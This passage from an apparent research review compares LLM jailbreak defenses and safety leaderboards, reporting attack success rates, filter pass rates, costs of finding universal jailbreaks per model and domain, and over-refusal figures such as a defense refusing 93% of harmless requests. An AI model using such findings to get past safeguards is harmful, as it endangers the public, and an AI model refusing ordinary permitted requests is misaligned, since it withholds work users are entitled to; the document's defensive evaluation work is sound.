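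In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against 16 defenses on a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. They took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had Llama Guard 3 judge every answer. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows seven of the defenses.

| Defense | Type | Average ASR | Highest ASR of any attack | Over-refusal |
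|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.2% | 92% | 5.2% |
| Safety-Tuning | fine-tuning on safe answers | 56.8% | 94% | 6.4% |
| Safe RLHF | reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 85% | 7.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | unlearning | 14.8% | 42% | 20.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | safety prompt | 10.2% | 74% | 17.6% |
| Self Evaluation | output check by a language model | 12.9% | 46% | 29.2% |
| Robust Aligned | check on altered copies of the request | 11.8% | 32% | 93.2% |
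| PromptGuard | input filter | 0.0% | 0% | 5.2% |

The paper calls the first three defenses "training-time", but they fine-tune a finished Vicuna, which makes them post-hoc methods.

The safety prompt has a lower average attack success rate than unlearning and leads to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests. But the AutoDAN attack succeeded on 74% of requests with the safety prompt, compared with 18% with unlearning. No attack succeeded on more than 42% of requests with unlearning, so a developer who expects attackers to find the best attack would choose unlearning.

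Robust Aligned has a low attack success rate mainly because it refuses almost everything, including 93% of the harmless requests. The results cover only one setting per defense, so they don't show whether a less strict version would still stop attacks.

Zhang and colleagues matched the base model, the requests and the judge, but not the effort that went into each defense. The three post-hoc methods each used about 1,000 training examples, which may be too few for reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report compute use or whether attacks that revise their prompts could query the defended model. GCG's attack success rate fell from 82% to 2% when a filter rejected unreadable text, which suggests that the attack wasn't designed to get past the filter. It is safest to treat all of these results as tests against static attacks, which aren't adapted to the defense.

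PandaGuard, a larger suite by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), covers 49 models, 19 attacks and nine defenses. Many attacks and defenses need a second language model, for example to rewrite a prompt. Shen and colleagues used the same small Llama model for all of them, so no method could benefit from a better one. This removes one of the distortions that Cruz and Hardt found in fairness research, where methods used different base models.

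However, every target faced a fairly weak attacker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had attack success rates (ASRs) below 3% with no added defense, so there was almost no room for improvement. Across all the models, defenses cut the ASR by roughly a third to a half. Shen and colleagues also compared the defenses' downsides and found that none was best on every measure. The suite's three main classes of defense (filters, prompts and changes to activations) all act at inference time, so the results don't help a developer decide between a filter and more training.

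### What filters change

Most jailbreak research tests attacks on models without filters, but commercial chatbots usually have them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six filters detect ten published attacks on seven models. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

The table shows results for TAP, an attack that succeeded on 98% of requests to the open model Mistral-7B when no filter was used. The last two columns come from separate tests of the same filters.

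| Filter | TAP prompts that passed undetected | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 28% | 5% | 0.46 |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 11% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3, a reasoning model | 1% | 14% | 7.22 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. They compare the ASR without a filter to the "pass rate", the share of attack prompts that a filter misses at both the input and the output. But a prompt can pass the filter and still get a useless answer. An attack on the whole system has to pass the filter and also produce harm, so

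*ASR of the whole system ≤ the smaller of the bare model's ASR and the pass rate*

For TAP on Mistral with LlamaGuard, the system's ASR is therefore at most 8%, down from 98%. In other cases the pass rate is misleading. GradSafe missed 85% of the DeepInception prompts aimed at GPT-4o, but this attack, which uses fictional scenes, worked on GPT-4o only 5% of the time even without a filter.

Some of the published figures can't be right. For one attack on GPT-4o, the paper reports that PromptGuard caught 99% of prompts at the input but let 29% through. The paper's text gives the processing times in milliseconds, while its table gives the same numbers in seconds. Seconds are more plausible for o3, which reasons before it answers.

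PromptGuard's results also conflict with those in *AISafetyLab*, where the filter stopped every attack without increasing over-refusal. Here it flagged every harmless request. PromptGuard classifies text as harmless, an injected instruction or a jailbreak, so the two studies may differ in whether an "injection" verdict blocks a user's request. A filter's name isn't enough to identify what a study tested, so a report also needs to give the version, the threshold and the verdicts that count as a block.

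The attacks were mostly designed to get past a model's training, not a filter. The low pass rates therefore show that a filter stops people who copy a published jailbreak. They don't contradict the findings of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past four filters most of the time.

### Hosted and downloaded models in one ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. One of its five tests uses common jailbreak techniques.

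According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model. Artificial Analysis therefore tests proprietary models through their makers' services, with any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out.

This is a reasonable way to find out which models are easiest to misuse. It doesn't show whether a proprietary model's training is better than an open model's, because the proprietary model may be behind a filter that the open model lacks. It also doesn't show how safe an open model would be in a chatbot, where the company running it could add its own filter. A motivated attacker could fine-tune the open model, and fine-tuning made all 21 models in TamperBench comply with harmful requests. Testing the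 downloaded weights unchanged may therefore make open models look safer than they are.

The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, and the choice of weights can change how models rank. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 93% and answers 95%. If refusals make up 70% of a simple weighted average, B leads by 93.6 to 93.3. If they make up 80%, A leads by 95.2 to 93.4. A customer whose users are mostly harmless can compare models better by looking at the two rates separately.

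Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API. The API can affect refusal rates more than the model does. *RefusalBench* compared 19 models on the same biological research prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as through other companies', with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 78 after allowing for differences between models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, so the study attributes the effect to the API rather than to the model's weights.

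### How FAR.AI tested hosted models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, avoided mixing hosted and downloaded models by testing only hosted ones. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

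The attacker's goals were 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every variant on every goal against four models would have taken about 2.2 million tests, so the researchers worked in stages:

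1. Each variant faced eight goals per domain and advanced in that domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 goals in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
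|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance. As a control, which many jailbreak studies lack, the researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. The jailbreaks therefore caused nearly all of the failures, rather than repetition.

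The gap between Grok and Gemini depends on how the attacks were chosen. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert's set.

Gemini and Grok used their highest reasoning setting throughout, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium setting in the first stage. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have narrowed the lead of the two models that did best rather than caused it.

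A more important limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers, because running them on so many goals would have been too expensive. They describe the test as a minimal standard. Static attacks can show that a model fails it, but are less useful for comparing the two models that passed. With no successes in 1,000 random variants, the 95% upper bound on the share of working variants is about 0.3%, so a pool of 100 million could still contain as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

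### A judge that misses a quarter of successes

Timm and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed on all three. Measured against human verdicts on 600 answers, the model wrongly labeled 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

These errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. A variant that really succeeded on 75% of goals would have an expected measured rate of

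*0.764 × 75% + 0.023 × 25% ≈ 58%*

A jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that succeeded on every goal would be expected to score only 67% and fall short of 75%.

This calculation assumes that the judge misses the same share of successes for every variant, which can't be quite true. In explosives, the calculation gives a maximum of 73%, yet Grok and Gemini both had universal jailbreaks there. Still, the judge may partly explain why neither model had any in biology. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the same judge.

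Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT either. Reviewers checking the judge read 100 random answers from an earlier model of each company, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review. But the judge's miss rate on these companies' models is still unknown, because the sample contained no successful jailbreaks to test it on.

### Which layer refused

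Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each API blocked a plain harmful request before the model generated anything. These are averages over the two sets of goals:

| Type of threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
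| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

None of the plain requests reached Claude Fable 5, so its perfect record on them is evidence about Anthropic's filters, not the model's training. In chemistry, OpenAI's API let almost every plain request through to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the system still gave no harmful answers, so a later layer must have stopped them. That layer could be the model's own refusal or an output filter.

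Biology is the only domain where Gemini and Grok had no universal jailbreaks, and the one where their APIs blocked the most plain requests. This suggests that input filters protected them there, although Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, may also have trained their models more carefully on biology. Only the companies can settle this, by testing the models with the filters switched off.

### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

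FAR.AI's headline result is that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the total spent on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the other two models, FAR.AI gives only a lower bound of about $14,200.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and 50 slight variations on the same idea are worth little more than one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries variants one at a time and stops at the first that works:

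*cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried before success × attempts per variant*

This estimate includes a correction for near-duplicates. The ranges below cover the domains in which a model had at least one universal jailbreak.

| Cost measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found |
| One at a time, with a quick first test | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | over $14,200 |
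| One at a time, with a full test of each | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | over $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, and changing the threshold and other settings did not alter that order. The dollar amounts are much less stable. For example, an attacker who skips the quick first test pays several times as much.

The choice of cost estimate can also change the order of the domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the one-at-a-time estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar, which lowers the average cost but doesn't help an attacker who needs only one.

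The announcement also describes the difference between models as more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. But the $58 is an average, while the $14,200 comes from the one-at-a-time method. By that method, Grok's median domain costs $164, so the difference is at least 87-fold and could be much higher.

The lower bound mostly reflects how much testing the researchers did, so it provides little information about any particular safeguard. It is the same $14,200 for Claude and GPT in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology.

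Dollar estimates also depend on what each company charges. If Google doubled the price of its API, Gemini would appear twice as expensive to break, with no change to its safeguards. FLOPs have a similar problem, since a larger model uses more of them per query and would appear harder to break for that reason alone. Dollars do capture a cost that API customers pay, but these estimates assume that the attacker already has the attack software and leave out the work of building it. The announcement says that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it on a market.

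A cheap jailbreak isn't necessarily dangerous, since the answers it produces may be wrong or no better than a web search. FAR.AI's judge did not check the answers for accuracy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating in November 2026 that combines how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. This rating would include severity, which a dollar figure leaves out, but it requires more judgment.

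### One attempt, or before and after

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its chemical and biological tests on 54 models and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are some of its results for models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
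|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A one-attempt rate is easy to compare between models because every model gets the same number of tries, but it doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose a tester runs 100 jailbreaks repeatedly against two models, and 1% of attempts succeed on each. On the first model, one jailbreak works every time and the other 99 never do, while on the second, every jailbreak works one time in 100. The models would tie on Gray Swan's measure, but FAR.AI's method would find a universal jailbreak only for the first. That model is more dangerous once somebody publishes the jailbreak that works.

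The industry consortium MLCommons measures how far jailbreaks lower each model's safety score, a difference called the resilience gap. For *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, researchers sent harmful requests to 39 text models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, and had the same automated judge score both sets of answers. With jailbreaks, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade. For five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.27 points.

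Because both scores come from the same system and judge, the drop must come from the attacks, apart from chance and any change in the judge's errors. But ranking models by the size of this gap can mislead. A model whose score falls from 98 to 88 has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 60 to 55 has a gap of only 5, even though it is much less safe both with and without the attacks. A model that answers every harmful request even without attacks would have no gap at all. Readers need both scores as well as the gap.

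MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade in the underlying safety test means a risk no higher than that of a reference set of available models. A model can therefore earn a good grade and still be unsafe if the whole industry is unsafe.

Sometimes two leaderboards use the same name for different tests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HarmBench scores on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard come from sending each harmful request directly to the model. The original HarmBench applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests and uses a different judge. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

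### Why users need scores for whole systems

Leaderboards are of limited use to researchers who want to know which defense works best. When Claude Fable 5 resists 1,500 attacks, its score doesn't show how much safety training, filters or other monitoring contributed. But most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing a product, so a score that includes the effect of its filters suits their purpose.

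Neither a hospital nor an attacker using Claude through Anthropic's API can get the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so a score for the bare model would describe something neither can use. It would also penalize companies that invest in filters instead of training, even if their customers end up with a safer service. Whole-system scores are even more useful to governments. FAR.AI points out in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable system anyone can use.

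The argument holds only for the system the testers used. A company can change a filter without renaming the model, so a score needs to include the test date. Another company may offer the same model with different filters, so anyone planning to use that version needs a separate test.

Whole-system scores are also weak evidence about what other developers should copy. The four systems differ in almost every respect, so comparing their scores can't show which layer of defense made the strongest safeguards effective, or whether a combination that took less investment would have done as well. FAR.AI's announcement attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. This is plausible, and the figures on blocked requests support it in Anthropic's case.

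| Comparison | What it ranks | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafetyLab | defenses | base model, requests, judge | defense, its setting and its computing cost |
| PandaGuard | models and defenses | attack methods, helper model | model, defense |
| Xin and colleagues | filters | requests, attack methods | filter, its threshold, target model |
| Artificial Analysis | hosted and open models | types of request, scoring rule | model, and whether it has filters |
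| FAR.AI | hosted models | attack variants, goals, judge | model, filters, reasoning level, API price |
| Gray Swan | models | number of attempts | model and its safeguards |
| MLCommons | models | judge, and each system before and after attack | model and its safeguards |

Only the three research comparisons change the defense while keeping the model the same. None of them includes data filtering or any other method used in a model's original training, so a developer planning a new model can't use them to choose between filtering the training data and relying on filters at run time.

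## A protocol for comparing methods across stages

In each of the seven cases, the published ranking depended on something other than the methods. Fairness researchers gave methods different amounts of slack, developers of image purifiers tested them using attacks with poor gradients, and one jailbreak got 392 tries while another got one. Fixing these errors did not favor any one stage. Fairness postprocessing ranked first once Cruz and Hardt gave it the same slack as the other methods, while image purifiers and prompt-injection filters, which also act at run time, did much worse when attacked properly.

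The cases differ mainly in how many choices they leave to the researcher. Chatbot tests leave the most, and the choice of goals, attacker's budget or judge can by itself reverse a ranking of methods. Under the following protocol, researchers make those choices before they see any results.

1. Name the decision.
2. Fix the base model and test it undefended.
3. Fix the goals and the attacker's access.
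4. Attack every defense adaptively, with equal budgets.
5. Match over-refusal.
6. Report fixed costs and costs per query.
7. Measure the judge's errors on each defense.
8. Report curves with their uncertainty.
9. Test combinations.

### Steps 1 to 3: what to hold fixed

A laboratory planning a new model can filter its training data, but a company that rents a model through an API can add only prompts and filters. The researcher should therefore write down who is choosing a method, which methods they could use, and the widest access that attackers are likely to gain during the model's lifetime. This record keeps the report from ranking methods its readers can't use, but it doesn't help if plans change, for example if the laboratory later releases the weights.

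All the defenses should start from the same base model, because otherwise a defense can get credit for robustness that the model already had. Data filtering makes this difficult, since it changes the pretraining that produces the base model. The closest match is a pair of models with the same design and training schedule, one trained on filtered text and the other on the same amount of unfiltered text.

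The undefended control should be able to follow instructions but not have been trained to refuse. A model that has only been pretrained is a poor control because it may fail at a harmful task simply by answering badly. Some outside testers already ask for a suitable version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses models for biological risks, requests copies without safety filters or safety fine-tuning so that it can measure what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

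If attacks rarely succeed on the control, the test is too easy to rank the methods. Even with a good control, two pretraining runs can differ by chance, and few developers can afford to repeat them. The ranking may also change on another base model, as it did for Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

Each defense should then face the same goals, with the same definition of success, and the goals should match the harm named in the decision. A test about harassment, for example, would give data filtering no chance to help, since filtering mainly removes factual knowledge. The researcher should hide the test goals from the defenses' developers. Results should be reported separately for each level of attacker access, because an average over hosted and open models could hide a reversal in how the defenses rank. These steps don't establish whether real attackers will want the same things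 as the testers.

### Steps 4 and 5: attacks and settings

The attacker's budget should cover designing the attack as well as running it. For a hosted model, the researcher can limit expert hours, queries and compute. For open weights, the budget also has to cover fine-tuning and the search for good fine-tuning settings, since some safeguards withstood one fine-tuning run but not five. The researcher should also attack the undefended model with the same budget, so that nobody mistakes the effect of repeated attempts for the effect of a clever attack.

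Researchers should run at least two different types of adaptive attack and report the higher attack success rate, because a safeguard that stops one type may be weaker against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna on 100 harmful requests. One of them, a guard model (a separate network that classifies prompts and answers), cut the success rate of a genetic search from 74% to 3%. Another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past the guard model on 19% of requests with one thirtieth of the search budget.

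This step is necessary even for methods that are accurate on ordinary prompts. In the same experiment, a probe on the model's activations ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless text.

If every defense faces adaptive attacks with the same budget, none will look strong just because nobody tried hard to break it. But these tests can't rule out a better attack that no tester has thought of.

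The next step is to match over-refusal, so that a defense doesn't look better just because it refuses more. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) adjusted several filter systems until each refused 15% of a set of harmless queries before comparing their ASRs. They acknowledge that 15% is too high for most uses and makes the test easier for the defenses. A lower rate would have been more informative for a developer, but the comparison between filters was fair in this respect.

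Companies sometimes change this setting between models. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so they block more harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Any comparison between Fable 5 and an older Claude model therefore also compares two filter settings.

Safety training has no threshold to adjust afterwards, so the researcher can either train several versions of different strictness or tune the filter until it refuses as many harmless requests as the trained model does. A model trained on filtered data may instead answer a harmless biology question incorrectly, so it is better to match methods on the share of harmless requests that get a useful answer than on refusals alone. Matching also avoids having to choose weights, which Artificial Analysis needs for its index.

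Two defenses that block the same share of one set of harmless requests may block different shares of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a set of general instructions, but the safeguards did not hold to that rate on other harmless text. A refusal also harms some users more than others. A vaccine researcher may lose a day's work, while someone who wanted a joke can ask for a different one.

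### Steps 6 to 8: costs, judges and chance

The report should give the fixed cost *F*, the cost per query *v* and the expected number of queries. It should also list what the defender must have, such as training data or access to activations. Without this information, a method can look cheap because the comparison ignores the stage where its costs occur. Some choices about what to count will still be debatable, such as whether the cost of data filtering includes the pretraining run.

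To measure judge error, people should label a sample of answers from every defense, without knowing which defense produced them. A simple random sample works poorly when ASR is low. If 5% of answers are harmful, 100 random answers will include about five harmful ones, which is too few to estimate how many the judge misses. It is better to sample separately from the answers the judge flagged and those it passed, label more of the suspicious ones, and weight the results to reflect the full set.

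This step prevents the judge's mistakes, such as penalizing circuit breaking for producing meaningless text, from determining the ranking. But people make mistakes too, and a reader without training in chemistry or biology may not be able to tell a working procedure from a plausible but useless one.

ASR should then be plotted against the attacker's budget, if possible at several operating points. If two defenses' curves cross, neither defense is better at every budget, which a single number would not show. The decision named in the first step determines which part of the graph matters.

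Uncertainty estimates should account for variation between runs as well as the number of goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the undefended model, and success on individual requests had a correlation of only 0.62 between runs. A single run can therefore mislead researchers about which goals a defense protects. Researchers should repeat the attack and, if possible, the safety training. To calculate intervals, they should resample whole goals instead of single tries, because tries on the same goal are not independent. These steps do not support claims about budgets larger than the largest one tested.

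### Step 9: why layers need a joint test

Developers usually combine several safety methods, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extra methods add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions. The simplest argument for combining methods is that their failure rates multiply, which is true only if the failures are independent. In that case, ten methods that each failed one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases.

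Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of attack prompts that get past two layers, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Suppose each layer lets through 10%. If *ρ* is 0, together they let through 1%, but if *ρ* is 0.5, they let through 5.5%. The second layer still helps, but far less than you would expect from multiplying the two rates.

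*ρ* is hard to estimate for adaptive attacks. If researchers attack each layer separately, they learn which goals an attacker can reach past each one, but the prompts differ, and a prompt that gets past one layer might not get past the other. If they send the same prompts to both layers, they can calculate *ρ*, but only for those prompts. Neither experiment shows what an attacker could achieve against the assembled system, where one layer may also change the next layer's input.

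Layers can also fail together because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 21 pairs of safeguards, and none had a correlation clearly above 0.62, the correlation between repeated runs of one attack. Accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association for pairs without the guard model. The safeguards were not independent, but there is little evidence that this was because their designs were similar.

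Predictions from testing each layer separately were too optimistic about both attacks and over-refusal. The combined system had a higher attack success rate than the single-layer results implied, wherever the data were good enough to tell. It also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Such a system would be useless to most people, so researchers need to match over-refusal for the whole combination as well as for each layer.

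McKenzie and colleagues found a similar problem when they attacked a pipeline of filters around a model. The pipeline stopped all the standard attacks on a set of severe requests, but failed on most of those requests when the researchers used an attack aimed at the whole pipeline. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions without an adaptive attacker. New rules cut one layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that the rest of the system had missed.

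Nearly all of this evidence concerns layers that act at run time. Methods from different stages may overlap less, since a run-time filter and a gap in the model's knowledge work very differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking extended the protection of models trained on filtered data, but they tested this pair of methods only on fairly small models. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about an ideal combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

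The useful quantity is a method's marginal contribution, the reduction in ASR from adding it to a particular system *S*:

*contribution of B to S = ASR(S) − ASR(S with B)*

Testing every combination of seven layers would take 128 experiments, including the one with no defense. Testing the full system, and then testing it with each layer removed in turn and the others left in place, takes only eight and shows what each layer contributes to the system the developer plans to use. But if two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that both are unnecessary.

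### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to stop a model from helping with one dangerous subject and is considering data filtering (A), safety training (B) and an output filter (C). Assume the developer has followed the protocol. It tested each system against adaptive attacks with the same budget, made sure each gives useful answers to the same share of harmless requests, and corrected each attack success rate (ASR) for the judge's errors.

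| System | ASR through an API | ASR with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 80% |
| A: data filtering | 40% | 45% |
| B: safety training | 20% | 80% |
| C: output filter | 10% | 80% |
| A + C | 5% | not tested |
| A + B + C | 4% | not tested |

Through the API, the output filter is the best single method and data filtering is the worst. With open weights, data filtering is the only method that helps, because attackers can undo or omit the other two. Averaging the two columns gives A 42.5%, C 45% and B 50%. That order is wrong for a hosted model, and the averages make C look almost as good as A for an open one.

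The value of safety training (B) depends on what else is in place. B lowers the attack success rate by 60 points (from 80% to 20%) when added to the undefended model, but by only one point (from 5% to 4%) when added to A and C. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives either one has to name the system B was added to.

Separate tests would not have predicted this. Compared with the undefended model, A lets through one half of successful attacks, B one quarter and C one eighth. If their effects were independent, A and C together would give

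*80% × 1/2 × 1/8 = 5%*

which is exactly the measured ASR. Adding B should then give 5% × 1/4 = 1.25%, but the measured figure is 4%. Most of the attacks that B can stop are ones that A or C would have stopped anyway.

The one-point gain might also be due to chance. With 300 goals, A + C would fail on 15 (5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1% to 8.1%) and the full system on 12 (4%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small with separate sets of goals, the developer would need about 6,700 goals per system. Using the same goals for both systems could reduce this to about 800, if adding B never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

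A company that only hosts its model should also test B + C before it pays for a new pretraining run. If adding a layer never helps the attacker, the ASR of B + C must lie between 4% (the full system) and 10% (C alone). If it is 5%, B + C would protect as well as A + C, and the company wouldn't need filtered pretraining to get that protection, but if it is 9%, data filtering would be worth considering.

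Safety training may still be worth keeping even though it contributes only one point. If the output filter fails, or somebody publishes a way around it, a model without safety training could be much easier to misuse. Safety training may also cover harms that data filtering and this output filter don't address. The company can estimate safety training's value as a backup by attacking A + B with the output filter switched off.

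### Existing standards

Several organizations have proposed ways to evaluate safeguards, mostly to judge a product or deployment rather than to compare methods from different stages. The closest to this protocol is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. It recommends shared benchmarks with separate results for each type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass, which gives roughly the same information as an undefended control.

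GovAI also wants results for every major deployment of a model, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. This corresponds to reporting each level of access separately. GovAI goes further than the protocol by including access controls and monitoring after release. Banning suspicious accounts may prevent more misuse than adding another filter, but a laboratory test of ASR does not measure that benefit.

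The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into a judgment about which attackers a deployment can withstand. These levels would be convenient for a regulator, but a developer would still need the separate results because two systems could reach the same level with very different costs or over-refusal rates.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process in which a developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can come from attacks on single components or on all of them together, and the institute wants outsiders to gather or review it. The process allows more freedom than the protocol in how each test is run. This suits a review of one system, but it allows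 differences between tests that would make a comparison unreliable.

The protocol should adopt the institute's practice of regular reassessment. A new jailbreak can suddenly reverse the ranking of two defenses, so a published comparison needs a date for its next test.

Wang, Ji and colleagues propose a narrower scheme for filters and similar guardrails. In *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), they score guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Security includes ASR and the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, and utility is the false positive rate on harmless queries. Efficiency is the extra delay and extra GPU memory, which they measure by running the model with and without the guardrail:

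*extra delay = time with guardrail − time without it*

This scheme compares a defended model's delay and memory use with those of an undefended control. It doesn't count the time and compute used in training, which matters when comparing methods from different stages. Safety training adds almost no delay or memory use when the model runs, so the scheme would record almost no overhead even if the training had taken weeks on a large cluster. The scheme works well for choosing between two ready-made filters.

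The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak rating of November 2026 scores attacks instead of defenses. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. The Forum's rating scores how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The total places the jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, and reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic had published a draft in July with similar criteria for cybersecurity.

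These ratings could correct a weakness of ASR, which counts every success equally. Two defenses might each fail on 5% of goals, but one might leak only information already in textbooks. In Anthropic's scheme, a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today adds nothing, because every scanner can detect it. Researchers who weight successes by severity should therefore use the tools available on a single date as the baseline for all the defenses, and also publish the unweighted ASR.

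### Whether attack effort can be equal

A critic could object that no two defenses face equal effort. An expert may know one defense well and have to learn the other from scratch. An hour spent rewriting prompts is also hard to compare with an hour of fine-tuning. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but the attackers could do different things to each, so that figure doesn't measure the quality of the safeguards alone.

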